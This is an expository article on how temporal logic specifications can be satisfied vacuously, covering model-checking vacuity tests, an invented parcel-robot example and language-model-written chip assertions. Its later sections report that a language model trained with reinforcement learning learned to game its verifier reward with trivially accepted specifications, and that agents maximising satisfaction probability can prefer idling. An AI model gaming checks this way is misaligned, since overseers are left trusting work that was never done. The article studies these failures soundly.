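# Vacuous and trivial satisfaction of temporal logic task specifications

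## Temporal logic formulas as objectives for learning agents

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating which events must or must never happen as a system runs, and in what order. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. It has mainly been used in model checking, where a tool searches every possible execution of a system for one that breaks the formula. More recently, researchers have used LTL formulas as goals in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward.

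A temporal logic formula can be true of a behaviour for a reason its writer did not have in mind. For example, "After every request, a delivery eventually follows" is true of a delivery service that receives no requests. Model checkers have long had tests for this. The problem is different for a learning agent because the agent often has some control over whether requests come. If it can prevent all requests, it can satisfy the formula without delivering anything.

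Researchers began using formal specifications in reinforcement learning partly to remedy faulty hand-written rewards. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2017) starts from the problem of reward hacking, in which an agent finds a policy that scores well but defeats the designer's purpose. It proposes that the designer write a formula and use a fixed procedure to generate the reward from it. On a Baxter robot that had to put bread in a toaster, the policy trained on the generated reward succeeded in all ten trials, while a hand-tuned reward failed to teach the task.

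Researchers still make much the same case. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) lists reward hacking among the weaknesses of ordinary reward functions that formal methods should address. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, 2026) is more cautious, noting that coarse or under-specified formulas often limit the approach in practice.

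### The parcel robot and its formula

As an invented example, a robot works shifts in a depot. It starts each shift in its dock, with a parcel waiting. It can press a call button, after which it sets off with the parcel for a counter across the floor. Only this delivery run is risky. The robot crashes with probability 0.02, fails to arrive before the shift ends with probability 0.03, and delivers the parcel with probability 0.95. It can also stay where it is, roll around the empty loading bay, or end the shift. Its owners want the parcel on the counter.

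LTL formulas use *atomic propositions*, simple statements that are true or false at each moment. The robot's task needs three: req (it has just pressed the button), del (a parcel has just reached the counter) and crash. A *labelling function* assigns to each state of the world the set of propositions true in it, and the sequence of those sets over one run is a *trace*. A good shift, in which the robot presses the button, drives for two steps and then delivers the parcel, might have the trace ∅, {req}, ∅, ∅, {del}, ∅, where ∅ means that no proposition is true. Details the labels leave out, such as the route, the speed or whether the parcel is upside down, don't affect whether a formula is satisfied.

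From propositions, LTL builds formulas with the usual connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (implies), plus four temporal operators. At a given position in a trace:

- X φ ("next") holds if φ holds at the next position.
- F φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds now or at some later position.
- G φ ("always") holds if φ holds now and at every later position.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds now or at some later position, and φ holds at every position before that one.

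A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at its first position. F φ is shorthand for true U φ, and G φ for ¬F¬φ. Pnueli's logic is defined over infinite traces, but training episodes end. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026), like many other papers in the field, therefore uses LTLf, the same logic over finite traces, where "later" only covers positions up to the last one.

The robot's formula is

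G(req → F del) ∧ G ¬crash.

The parcel formula requires that a delivery follow at some point whenever the robot presses the button, and that the robot never crash. The first half is a *response formula*, an ordinary kind of training objective. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that must follow LTL instructions, includes the task (GF b) ∧ G(b → F g) ∧ G ¬(y ∨ m). The letters stand for coloured zones, and the agent must keep coming back to blue, go to green after every visit to blue, and never touch yellow or magenta. The clause GF b requires the agent to visit blue, whereas the parcel formula has no clause that requires the robot to press the button.

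That omission matters because a → b is short for ¬a ∨ b, which is true whenever a is false. So req → F del is true at every position where the robot is not pressing the button, regardless of deliveries. The results for six shifts are as follows.

| What the robot does | Trace | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays in the dock | ∅, ∅, ∅, ∅, ∅, ∅ | true |
| Rolls about the bay, never presses | ∅, ∅, ∅, ∅, ∅, ∅ | true |
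| Ends the shift at once | ∅ | true |
| Presses and delivers | ∅, {req}, ∅, ∅, {del}, ∅ | true |
| Presses and does not arrive | ∅, {req}, ∅, ∅, ∅, ∅ | false |
| Presses and crashes | ∅, {req}, ∅, {crash}, ∅, ∅ | false |

Four of the six satisfy the formula, and only one of those four moves a parcel.

### Safety and liveness

The formula requires some behavior as well as prohibiting some, so the problem is not simply that it is the wrong type of formula. This follows from Leslie Lamport's 1977 distinction between safety properties, which prohibit something bad from happening, and liveness properties, which require something good to happen eventually.

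A *safety* property rules out some bad thing. Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined this formally in *Defining Liveness*: if an infinite trace violates a safety property, it has a finite prefix whose every infinite continuation also violates the property. Such a prefix is now called a *bad prefix*, as in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). For G ¬crash, the bad prefixes are those that contain a crash.

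A *liveness* property requires something good to happen eventually. No finite sequence of steps can violate it, because every such sequence has some continuation that satisfies it. G(req → F del) is a liveness property, since a robot that pressed the button a thousand steps ago and has delivered nothing could still deliver on the next step. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The parcel formula is written as a conjunction of these two parts.

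Computer scientists have long known that inactivity is an easy way to be safe. Lamport's online tutorial *Session 9 Liveness* gives the example of mutual exclusion, the rule that two processes must never be in their critical sections (the stretches of code that only one may run at a time) together. An algorithm in which no process ever enters its critical section satisfies the rule trivially. More generally, a system that does nothing satisfies plain prohibitions. Hillel Wayne writes in his newsletter Computer Things that such a system satisfies all safety properties, which is a little too broad under the formal definition. "Deliver within twenty steps" is also a safety property, since twenty steps without a delivery violate it permanently, and an idle robot violates it.

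Adding a liveness property, the standard way to require a system to do something, does not always prevent trivial satisfaction. The parcel formula already has one, and the robot in the dock still satisfies it. Alpern and Schneider noted the reason in 1985, while showing that "leads-to" properties fall outside a narrower definition of liveness they had considered. A leads-to property requires an event of one type to follow every event of another, so it holds on an execution in which neither event happens, as when the robot stays in the dock.

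### Policies and satisfaction probability

A temporal logic formula is true or false of a single trace. An agent in an uncertain world can produce many different traces, so its success has to be the probability that its trace satisfies the formula.

The standard model is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states and, for every state and action, a probability distribution over the state that comes next. "Markov" means that this last distribution depends only on the present state and action and not on anything earlier. A *policy* π is the agent's rule of choice: it maps each state to a distribution over actions. Policy and environment together generate runs at random, and the labelling function turns each run into a trace τ. The *satisfaction probability* of a formula φ under π is the chance that such a trace satisfies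 φ:

Pr(π ⊨ φ) = E[1(τ ⊨ φ)],

where 1(·) is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the field, define the whole learning problem as finding a policy that maximises this number in an environment whose transition probabilities the agent does not know.

A parcel robot policy that always presses the button has satisfaction probability 1 − 0.02 − 0.03 = 0.95, and one that stays in the dock has probability 1. A policy that tosses a fair coin at the start of the shift to choose between the two has probability 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.975. We can't tell from 0.975 alone how many parcels reached the counter.

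### From formula to reward

Learning algorithms maximise reward, so the formula has to be turned into a reward function. An ordinary reward function depends only on the current state and action. But whether a robot parked in the bay at the end of the shift should be rewarded also depends on whether it pressed the button earlier and what happened as a result. Computing the reward therefore requires a record of the past.

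The usual device is an *automaton*, a machine with finitely many states that changes state as it reads the labels of a trace one by one. Software can translate any LTL formula into an automaton. The automaton for the parcel formula needs three states, which we call clear, pending and crashed, and it starts in clear.

1. Any label that contains crash moves it to crashed, and it stays there.
2. From clear, a label with req and without del moves it to pending.
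3. From pending, a label with del moves it back to clear.
4. Every other label leaves it where it is.

The automaton *accepts* a finite trace if it is in clear when the trace ends. On the successful delivery it passes through clear, pending, pending, pending, clear, clear, and accepts. On the shift in the dock it stays in clear throughout, so it accepts that trace too. The starting state is also the accepting state, and the automaton leaves it only if the robot presses the button or crashes.

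Running the automaton beside the environment produces a *product MDP*, whose states are pairs such as (loading bay, clear) and (loading bay, pending). Because these are now separate states, a reward can treat them differently. The product also gives a way to compute the probability of satisfaction. For the parcel formula, this is the probability that the automaton state is clear when the shift ends. For the automata in *Efficient control of multi-agent robust MDPs through tensor trees* (2026), which have no transitions out of the accepting state, it is the probability of ever reaching that state in the product. A program doesn't have to build the full product. It can store the current automaton state and update it from the labels at each step, as described in *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025). Bacchiani adds that the update must use the label of the state the agent actually arrives in, not the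 one it leaves, which matters when the environment is random.

For episodes of finite length, the simplest reward is 1 at the end if the automaton accepts and 0 if it does not. A policy's expected reward then equals its satisfaction probability, so the same policies maximise both. Jothimurugan and colleagues state this as a theorem. However, the agent gets no feedback until the episode ends, and on a long task it may need a great many episodes before it receives a nonzero reward. Designers therefore often add intermediate rewards, for instance for getting closer to a goal region.

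An infinite trace has no final step at which to give a reward. The automaton accepts the trace if it passes through accepting states infinitely often, so the agent receives a reward at each visit to one. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) is a recent example of the same route from formula to automaton to product to reward. Discounting complicates this approach because it makes a reward count for less the later it comes. Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, prove that if the rewards are small enough and the discount factor is close enough to 1, a policy that maximises reward also maximises satisfaction probability. Both thresholds depend on the environment. In their test maze, rewards of at most 0.1 with a discount factor of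 0.99 led to the best policy, but raising the limit on rewards to 0.5 or lowering the discount factor to 0.9 did not lead to it.

Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. Jothimurugan and colleagues give an example in which the agent must eventually reach a goal state. The first of two actions reaches it on the next step with probability 0.5, and otherwise never does. The second is certain to reach it eventually, but has only a small probability ε of doing so at each step. The second action is better under the formula, because it satisfies it with probability 1 rather than 0.5. Suppose instead that the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step spent in the goal state, with a discount factor of 0.99 and ε = 0.001. Their expressions then give an expected reward of 49.5 for the first action and about 8.9 for the second. For any fixed discount factor, there is an ε that reverses the ranking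 in this way.

Most of the theory in this area is about this kind of mismatch between the reward and the formula. The parcel robot's problem remains even when the reward matches the formula perfectly.

### Vacuous and trivial satisfaction

*Vacuous satisfaction* is a term from model checking. A formula holds vacuously if it would still hold after some part of it was replaced with true or false, whichever makes the formula stricter. If false replaces del in the parcel formula, no delivery can count, and the formula becomes G(req → F false) ∧ G ¬crash. This is equivalent to G ¬req ∧ G ¬crash, which requires that there is never a press or a crash. The robot that delivers does not satisfy this stricter formula, but the robot in the dock does, so the docked robot's success on the original formula does not depend on del.

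*Trivial satisfaction* is the wider case, in which a formula holds through behaviour that skips the intended work, whether or not a vacuity test flags it. Suppose ten parcels are waiting instead of one. The robot presses once, delivers one parcel and parks for the rest of the shift, leaving nine in the dock. The vacuity test does not flag this behaviour, because the formula would now fail if false replaced del.

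It is easy to write such a formula without noticing. Alechina and Logan's lecture slides, *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic*, describe an agent that was supposed to sail a boat round a course and earned points for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. It learned to go back and forth on a single tile. The slides present declarative specifications as a way to mitigate this problem and give an LTL formula for the correct behaviour. One of its four clauses, G(up → X((¬up) U right)), requires that after an "up" arrow the boat reach a "right" arrow before it sees "up" again. The other three clauses do the same for right to down, down to left, and left to up.

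The formula rules out going back and forth, but all four clauses are conditionals, so a boat that never enters an arrow tile satisfies them all. Alechina and Logan interpret the formula over infinite paths, where a boat that keeps circling also satisfies it. Over a finite episode, only a boat that avoids the arrow tiles satisfies it, because the formula requires another arrow tile after each one entered, including the last.

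## How model checkers define and detect vacuity

Hardware engineers encountered vacuous satisfaction long before anyone trained agents to satisfy temporal logic formulas. The simplest case is an implication whose antecedent (the "if" part) is never true. Derek Beatty and Randal Bryant named this *antecedent failure* in 1994. In a chip design, the cause may be an error in the *environment*, the part of the model that supplies the design's inputs. The model checker correctly reports that the property holds. It produces a counterexample, an execution the engineer can step through, only when a property fails, so nothing prompts the engineer to investigate a pass.

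*Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 1997) reports that at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, about 20% of formulas typically passed vacuously during the first verification runs of a new hardware design. It adds that every vacuous pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. The paper presents both claims as practical experience rather than counts from named designs.

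### From antecedent failure to a general definition

Antecedent failure applies only to implications, but other formulas can also contain irrelevant parts. Beer and colleagues therefore defined vacuity in terms of replacing subformulas. A subformula ψ *does not affect* a formula φ in a system M if replacing ψ with any other formula does not change whether φ holds in M. A formula *passes vacuously* in M if it holds in M and at least one of its subformulas does not affect it.

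Taken literally, the definition requires checking infinitely many replacements. The IBM group found a class of formulas, w-ACTL, for which one is enough. ACTL is a fragment of computation tree logic (CTL), a relative of LTL that combines temporal operators with path quantifiers. AG means "always, on every path" and AF means "eventually, on every path". In w-ACTL, at most one side of each "and", "or" or "until" is considered interesting, so each formula has a single smallest interesting subformula. The tool replaces that subformula with false and checks the result, which the group called the *witness formula*. For AG(req → AF del), the witness formula is AG(req → AF false), which is equivalent to AG ¬req. If the witness formula holds, the original passed vacuously. This check takes one more run, on a formula no harder to check than the original.

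Kupferman and Vardi (1999), in *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking*, dropped both restrictions. Their method covers CTL*, a logic that contains both LTL and CTL. It tests whether each subformula affects the result, including those the IBM method skips as uninteresting, such as the request in a response formula.

### The test on a response formula

We can illustrate the general test with the first half of the parcel formula, G(req → F del). We assume for now that the depot floor is safe and that shifts never end, since model checkers normally work with infinite traces.

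1. Find the *polarity* of each proposition. Without the arrow, the formula is G(¬req ∨ F del). An even number of negations stands over del (none), so its polarity is positive: making del true at more positions can only help the formula. An odd number stands over req (one), so its polarity is negative, and making req true more often can only hurt. When the arrow stays in, the left side of an implication counts as one negation.
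2. Build a *strengthening* for each proposition, by replacing it with false if its polarity is positive and with true if it is negative. As before, replacing del leaves G ¬req, "nobody ever presses the button". Replacing req gives G(true → F del), which is GF del, "deliveries go on forever".
3. Run the model checker on each strengthening.
4. If a strengthening holds, the formula passed vacuously, and the replaced proposition is the one that did no work.

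Three depots, all of which satisfy G(req → F del), give three different readings.

| Depot | G ¬req | GF del | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The button is broken and no press registers | holds | fails | vacuous: del does not matter |
| A timer sends the robot out every hour, pressed or not | fails | holds | vacuous: req does not matter |
| Each press leads to a delivery, and presses may stop | fails | fails | not vacuous |

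Kupferman and Vardi's extension catches a problem at the second depot that a check for antecedent failure misses. Somebody presses the button there, so the antecedent holds, but the wire from the button could be cut without anyone noticing.

Because of the polarities, testing one constant covers infinitely many replacements. If the formula still holds with false in place of del, it holds with any other replacement, since every other replacement is true at least as often. Larger subformulas such as F del don't need separate tests. Purandare and Somenzi point out in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* (2002) that if no replacement of a single proposition passes, no replacement of a larger subformula passes either.

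A failed strengthening is also useful because it gives the engineer a trace to examine after a pass. When G ¬req fails in the third depot, the model checker returns a counterexample, an execution that contains a press. The depot satisfies the original formula, so a delivery follows that press. A trace like this, which satisfies the formula but not its strengthening, is an *interesting witness*. Kupferman and Vardi require a single trace that violates every strengthening at once. To find one, they have the model checker try to prove that no such trace exists, and they keep the counterexample. The successful shift from the first section, with one press, one delivery and then nothing forever, qualifies because it contains a press and its deliveries stop. Deciding whether an interesting witness exists is PSPACE-complete for LTL, as is LTL model checking.

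Vacuity in this sense applies only to a whole system that satisfies the formula in every execution. With the risky floor back, the robot that always presses violates G(req → F del) because on some shifts it does not arrive, so a model checker rejects it without checking for vacuity. Learned policies often satisfy a formula on some runs and violate it on others. Bacchiani adapts the idea of vacuity to them with a measurement made on the policy.

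### When a proposition has both polarities

The shortcut fails when the same proposition helps a formula in one place and hurts it in another. Say the depot's owners want a retired robot left wherever it is, and write

G docked ∨ G ¬docked,

that is, it is always in the dock or never in it. The first docked is positive and the second negative. Replace both with true and the left half holds. Replace both with false and the right half holds. Both constants pass in every system, including one where the formula plainly depends on where the robot is. The harmful replacement is one that is true at some moments and false at others, which no constant can supply.

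Testing for vacuity takes little computation when a proposition occurs several times with the same polarity, because one constant is the worst case for every occurrence. When the polarities are mixed, the tool may have to search through combinations of truth values over the system's states. Kupferman and Vardi proved that the problem is co-NP-complete for CTL formulas with repeated subformulas, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case.

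A tool can avoid the problem of mixed polarity by testing each occurrence of a subformula separately, since a single occurrence normally has one polarity. Purandare and Somenzi do this, and they skip everything under an exclusive-or, where making one operand true can make the result true or false depending on the other operand. Testing occurrences separately can give a different result from testing them together. In F del ∨ F del, replacing either del with false doesn't change whether the formula holds, but replacing both makes it false.

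### Three definitions that disagree

In *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic*, Armoni and colleagues (2003) asked what "any replacement" should range over when polarity does not settle this. There are three possible ranges.

The *syntactic* definition allows replacements that are formulas written with the system's own propositions. The *structure-based* definition allows any assignment of true or false to the states of the model, so a replacement must have the same value each time the system returns to a state. The *trace-based* definition allows a replacement to be true or false at any position of any execution, whatever state the system is in.

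For a proposition with a single polarity, all three reduce to the constant test and agree. They disagree on the retired robot. The robot sits in the dock forever, which a model can represent as either one state that loops back to itself or two states, for even and odd minutes, that alternate. Both states of the second model carry only the label docked, so the two models generate exactly the same trace.

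| Model | Syntactic | Structure-based | Trace-based |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One state | docked does not matter | docked does not matter | docked matters |
| Two states | docked does not matter | docked matters | docked matters |

In both models, every moment satisfies the same LTL formulas, so any replacement written in LTL is constant along the trace, and the specification is vacuous under the syntactic definition. The structure-based definition allows a replacement that is true in even minutes and false in odd ones, provided the model has two states to which the two values can be assigned. The trace-based definition always allows this replacement.

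I expect an engineer would want the last column. The retired robot satisfies the formula because it is always docked, so the proposition docked matters, and the answer should not depend on whether the model tracks the minutes. The syntactic definition has a related weakness, because adding a label for even minutes to the two-state model flips the verdict even though the robot has not changed. Armoni and colleagues favour the trace-based definition, which also takes little computation to check. The tool replaces docked with a fresh proposition, lets it vary freely like an outside input, and runs ordinary LTL model checking once.

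### Triggers that take several steps

Chip designers usually write specifications in industrial languages such as SystemVerilog Assertions (SVA) rather than plain LTL. These languages add regular expressions for sequences of events. A depot specification might read "whenever a press is followed by the gate opening and then by the lift arriving, a delivery must follow". The sequence in this specification matches or fails to match a stretch of the trace, rather than being true or false at a single moment, so replacing it with true or false has no obvious meaning.

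*Regular Vacuity* (Bustan et al., 2005) extends the definition to formulas that contain regular expressions. A regular expression does not affect a formula if the formula still holds no matter which set of stretches of the trace replaces the expression. Checking for this is decidable, but the general method adds an exponential blow-up to the one that LTL model checking already has. The paper also proposes weaker definitions that ordinary model checking can handle.

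Ben-David, Fisman and Ruah (2007) instead narrowed the definition of vacuity in *Temporal Antecedent Failure*. They had found that users did not regard every vacuity as a problem, and that detection could be slow, so users might wait a long time for a result that did not interest them. Their definition covers only cases where the sequence in the antecedent never runs to completion. Suppose a specification requires a delivery whenever someone presses the button, the gate opens, and the lift comes right after. If people press the button and the gate opens each time, but the lift never comes right after the gate, a check that a press occurs would pass even though the obligation to deliver never arises. The automaton that tracks the sequence reveals the failure because it never reaches the state for a completed match. In the group's experience, this kind of vacuity always indicated a problem.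 The IBM laboratory had reported the same of its own restricted test ten years earlier.

### Formulas that are vacuous in every system

So far vacuity has been a relation between a formula and a system, but a formula can also be at fault by itself. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues (2008), in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, call a formula *inherently vacuous* if every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. They show that this happens exactly when replacing some part of the formula gives a simpler formula with the same meaning.

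Suppose the depot's owners, worried about an idle robot, add a clause that deliveries must never stop:

G(req → F del) ∧ GF del.

If deliveries go on forever, a delivery always lies ahead, whether or not anyone has just pressed the button. The first clause therefore adds nothing. Replacing req in it with true leaves the meaning unchanged, and the whole formula is equivalent to GF del. The owners may have wanted that, or they may have thought the button still had a role. They can detect the redundancy before building a robot, because the check needs only the formula. For LTL, this check is in the same complexity class as satisfiability checking.

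The parcel formula passes this check. It is not inherently vacuous, because systems in which a press leads to a delivery and nothing crashes satisfy it non-vacuously. Checking the text of the specification alone would therefore not have revealed the problem with the robot in the dock.

### What the thorough test finds

Purandare and Somenzi examined whether testing every leaf of a formula was worth the effort compared with IBM's single replacement. They ran both methods on 88 models, including bus protocols, arbiters, a vending machine and a game of tic-tac-toe, and checked 588 CTL formulas, of which 470 passed. Replacing the leaves of the passing formulas one at a time gave 2,880 strengthenings. Of these, 547 held, showing that 100 formulas in 35 models had passed vacuously.

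That is 17% of all the formulas and 21% of those that passed, close to IBM's figure, though most of these were not first runs of new designs. The passes were very unevenly spread. Nine models account for 459 of the 547, including one with 128, while a bus arbiter with 33 properties and 300 strengthenings had none. The IBM test applied to 411 of the formulas and flagged 34 of them, in 8 models.

The coarser test misses the problem in their best example, a floating-point multiplier that takes three clock cycles per operation. Its properties have the form AG(p → AX AX AX q), where AX means "at the next step, on every path", so q must hold three cycles after p does. The IBM test replaces q with false, which reduces the property to AG ¬p. This formula is false because p holds in the first cycle, so the test reports no vacuity.

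Replacing all the leaves gave very different results. One of the multiplier's properties requires that if a computation starts with two valid inputs, its output is valid. Of its 24 strengthenings, 20 held. Examining them showed that the environment never assigned a value to the multiplier's start input, and that overflow could corrupt the most significant bit of the exponent. It also showed that the output was always valid, so the condition about valid inputs was redundant. The first two are bugs in the model. The third is a weakness in the property, which the engineer can replace with a stronger one.

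Thorough vacuity detection took about as long as plain model checking on most of the models, and occasionally less. Checking every strengthening of a formula separately would be slow, but each one holds in a subset of the states where the original holds, so the sets computed for one formula give bounds that speed up checking the others.

### Which vacuous passes are harmless

Some of the vacuous passes revealed nothing useful. In the dining philosophers problem, a textbook puzzle about sharing chopsticks, the property says that two neighbours never hold the same chopstick at once. The model describes each philosopher as thinking, holding the left chopstick, holding the right one or holding both. The thorough test reported that the property could be written more compactly in terms of who holds which chopstick. Because the compact version is equivalent, the engineer gains nothing, and Purandare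 and Somenzi accept such reports as noise. The result for a circuit that averages the smallest and largest numbers in a stream was somewhat more useful. It revealed no error, but it did reveal an unnoticed regularity of the circuit that allowed a stronger property to be written. Purandare and Somenzi judged the ratio of signal to noise to be good overall, with most vacuous passes leading to better verification.

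I think this is consistent with IBM's statement that vacuous passes always indicated a problem, mostly because IBM's test was coarser. If a formula still passes after its entire consequence is replaced with false, its triggering condition usually never occurs. But there are many harmless reasons a formula might still pass after only one of its 24 leaves is replaced.

The test can report vacuity in the depot for an innocent reason. Suppose customers keep pressing the button forever and every press leads to a delivery. Then deliveries also go on forever, so GF del holds and the test reports that req does not matter, even though each delivery happened because somebody pressed the button. The test misses this because the strengthenings compare truth values along executions and contain no information about causes.

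A vacuous pass can also be harmless because it is what the designer hopes for. For example, an owner might add G(crash → F repair), which requires every crash to be followed by a repair. A robot that never crashes satisfies this vacuously, which is the best possible outcome. But the formula has the same shape as G(req → F del), and both are vacuously true when their trigger never occurs, so the vacuity test flags both. Only the owner knows that presses are wanted and crashes are not, because neither formula includes that information.

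### Assertions written by language models

The same problem has reappeared with language models that draft assertions for chip designs. Usually, a model reads the specification and writes assertions in SVA, and a formal tool, often Cadence's JasperGold, tries to prove that the design's source code satisfies them. Scoring the model by how many assertions the tool proves rewards vacuous assertions, because they are easy to prove.

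In *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation*, Mali and Karfa (2026) ran two existing assertion-generation frameworks, SANGAM and AssertionForge, on two designs each and counted the vacuous assertions separately.

| Design | Framework | Assertions written | Vacuous | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| i2c | SANGAM | 245 | 72 | 29.4% |
| i2c | AssertionForge | 256 | 58 | 22.7% |
| GA_68 | SANGAM | 180 | 39 | 21.7% |
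| GA_68 | AssertionForge | 224 | 75 | 33.5% |

In total, 244 of 905 assertions (27%) were vacuous. The paper's figure of 35.88% for the last row does not match its counts. The denominators include assertions that the tool could not prove, so the vacuous share of proved assertions is at least as high.

The cause Mali and Karfa emphasise is that the language model invents or misremembers a signal name. The signal does not exist in the design, so an antecedent that depends on it may never be true. In a separate trial on a small adder, 4 of 20 assertions referred to a signal, tmp, that appeared only in the specification. One of them states that whenever tmp is true, the lowest bit of the sum is the opposite of the correct value. If tmp is never true, a correct adder still satisfies this assertion. The vacuous assertions also inflated the coverage scores that engineers use to judge whether they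 have checked enough of a design. These scores were between 70% and 86% on the tool's combined measure.

If wrong names are the main cause of vacuity, removing them should remove most of it, and there is some evidence for that. *Verify the Verifier* (Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for bugs that a chip's existing tests had missed. The system gave Claude Opus 5.5 the exact signal names from the design, and a simple program discarded any assertion that used a name not in the design. A proof of a remaining assertion counted only if JasperGold also showed that the antecedent was reachable. Of 167 assertions, 10 fell into a single group of those that were vacuous, undecided or held on both the faulty and the correct design, so at most 6% were vacuous. The designs and the task differ from Mali and Karfa's, so the comparison is loose. The reachability check is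 also the old test for antecedent failure, so it would catch the broken button in the depot but miss the hourly timer.

*LASA* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, 2025) reports a similarly low figure, but it deserves less trust. A language model with nine theorems about vacuity in its prompt classified 357 of 377 correct properties across eight designs as non-vacuous. Several of the theorems are results about computational complexity, such as that a certain problem is PSPACE-complete, which no individual property could satisfy or violate. Except in cases of inherent vacuity, whether a property is vacuous also depends on what the design does, which a model checker is meant to determine.

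Other groups measure whether assertions catch bugs, but don't measure vacuity directly. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AssertLLM2*, tested six language models on 83 designs. GPT-5.2 wrote about 30 valid assertions per design, of which JasperGold proved 22. But when the researchers planted bugs in the designs, the proved assertions caught only 10% of them. Vacuity is one of several possible reasons, since a non-vacuous assertion can still check something shallow. *SpecAlign* (2026) found 46 assertions that JasperGold had proved although they contradicted the specification, and lists vacuity as a possible explanation, along with wrong scope and excessive constraints.

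Another test plants bugs in the design and leaves the formula unchanged, the reverse of the vacuity test. An assertion whose trigger never fires will usually still pass if the bug doesn't make the trigger fire. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis, 2026) describes a filter that plants 20 bugs per round and returns the assertions to the language model for strengthening if they catch fewer than 85% of the valid bugs. On six of seven designs, the final assertions caught at least 90%. On the seventh, a memory controller, they caught 36.8%, and more rounds did not help. The paper attributes this to the planted bugs, many of which changed timing in ways that had no visible effect within the number of cycles the tool explored.

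The vacuous assertions in all of these systems are mistakes, but a model can also learn to produce them during training because they earn reward. *Re:Form* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach a language model to write specifications for programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The reward depended on whether the specification was consistent with the code. *Re:Form* reports that the model learned to exploit this reward by writing weak specifications that the verifier accepted trivially, and the researchers had to add a further reward for stronger ones.

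The training method in *SpecRL* (2026) gives zero reward to the annotations "ensures true" and "requires false". Every program satisfies the first. The second sets a precondition that can never hold, so the specification is satisfied through antecedent failure. *SpecRL* argues that without this penalty, an empty specification that verifies can receive more reward than a serious attempt that does not, so the model may settle on empty specifications and need many updates to recover.

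## Why maximising satisfaction probability does not favour the intended behaviour

Most methods for learning from LTL formulas look for the policy with the highest satisfaction probability. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) calls this the standard starting point, and recent work such as *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) still starts there. This probability depends on how often a policy's traces satisfy the formula, but not on which satisfying traces they are, so a satisfying trace that spends the shift in the dock counts as much as one that makes a delivery.

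### When idling and delivering tie

Suppose the depot floor is safe, so a robot that presses the button always delivers. Its trace satisfies the parcel formula on every shift, and so does the trace of a robot that stays in the dock. Both policies have satisfaction probability 1, which is the maximum, so both are optimal, as is any policy that chooses between them at random. Neither more training nor a better algorithm can separate them.

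Bacchiani shows such a tie in FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent crosses a grid to a goal without falling into holes. If the agent enters an "act" square, one clause of the formula requires it to visit a "reset" square later. Two eight-move paths reach the goal safely. One crosses the act square and later the reset square, while the other avoids the act square and so satisfies the clause vacuously. Both have satisfaction probability 1 and the same task reward, the two figures that papers normally report.

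### Any risk turns the tie into a preference

Let q be the probability that the robot presses the button during a shift, and r the probability that it then delivers without crashing. The trace satisfies the formula if the robot never presses, which has probability 1 − q, or if it presses and succeeds, which has probability qr. So

Pr(π ⊨ φ) = (1 − q) + qr = 1 − q(1 − r).

If r = 1, the satisfaction probability is 1 for every value of q, so all values tie. If r is below 1, the probability falls as q rises, and the only maximum is at q = 0. On the risky floor, r is 0.95, so the satisfaction probability is 0.95 for always pressing and 1 for never pressing.

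Idling is still the best policy when the robot is more reliable. With r = 0.999, delivering scores 0.999 and idling scores 1, a gap so small that a learner would need thousands of shifts to detect it.

Delivering more often lowers the robot's probability of satisfying the formula. Suppose the owners require all of the next ten shifts to satisfy it, and the risks are independent across shifts. A robot that delivers in one of the ten shifts meets this requirement with probability 0.95, compared with 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, for a robot that delivers in all ten.

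The calculation assumes that a robot in the dock is perfectly safe. If a forklift sometimes hits it there, a shift without a press satisfies the formula with some probability s below 1. The total probability of satisfaction is then s − q(s − r), and pressing is better exactly when r is greater than s. With s = 0.9, the robot should go out and deliver, but only because the floor is safer than the dock. The calculation also assumes that the robot decides whether anyone presses the button, which is not true of every trigger.

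### What automaton rewards add

The usual reward scheme for infinite traces gives a reward each time the automaton visits an accepting state. An idle robot receives this reward at every step because the parcel automaton never leaves the accepting state *clear*. A robot that presses the button receives nothing while the automaton is in *pending*.

This comparison treats a shift as endless and a robot that fails to arrive as one that never arrives. The successful trace from the first section spends three steps in pending and then stays in clear forever. With a reward of 1 per visit to clear and a discount factor of 0.9, idling has a return of 10. A delivery on the safe floor has a return of 10 − (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about 7.56, although it satisfies the formula with the same probability. The loss is greater for a robot that presses again after every delivery. It spends three steps out of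 four in pending, so its long-run average reward is 0.25 per step, compared with 1 for idling.

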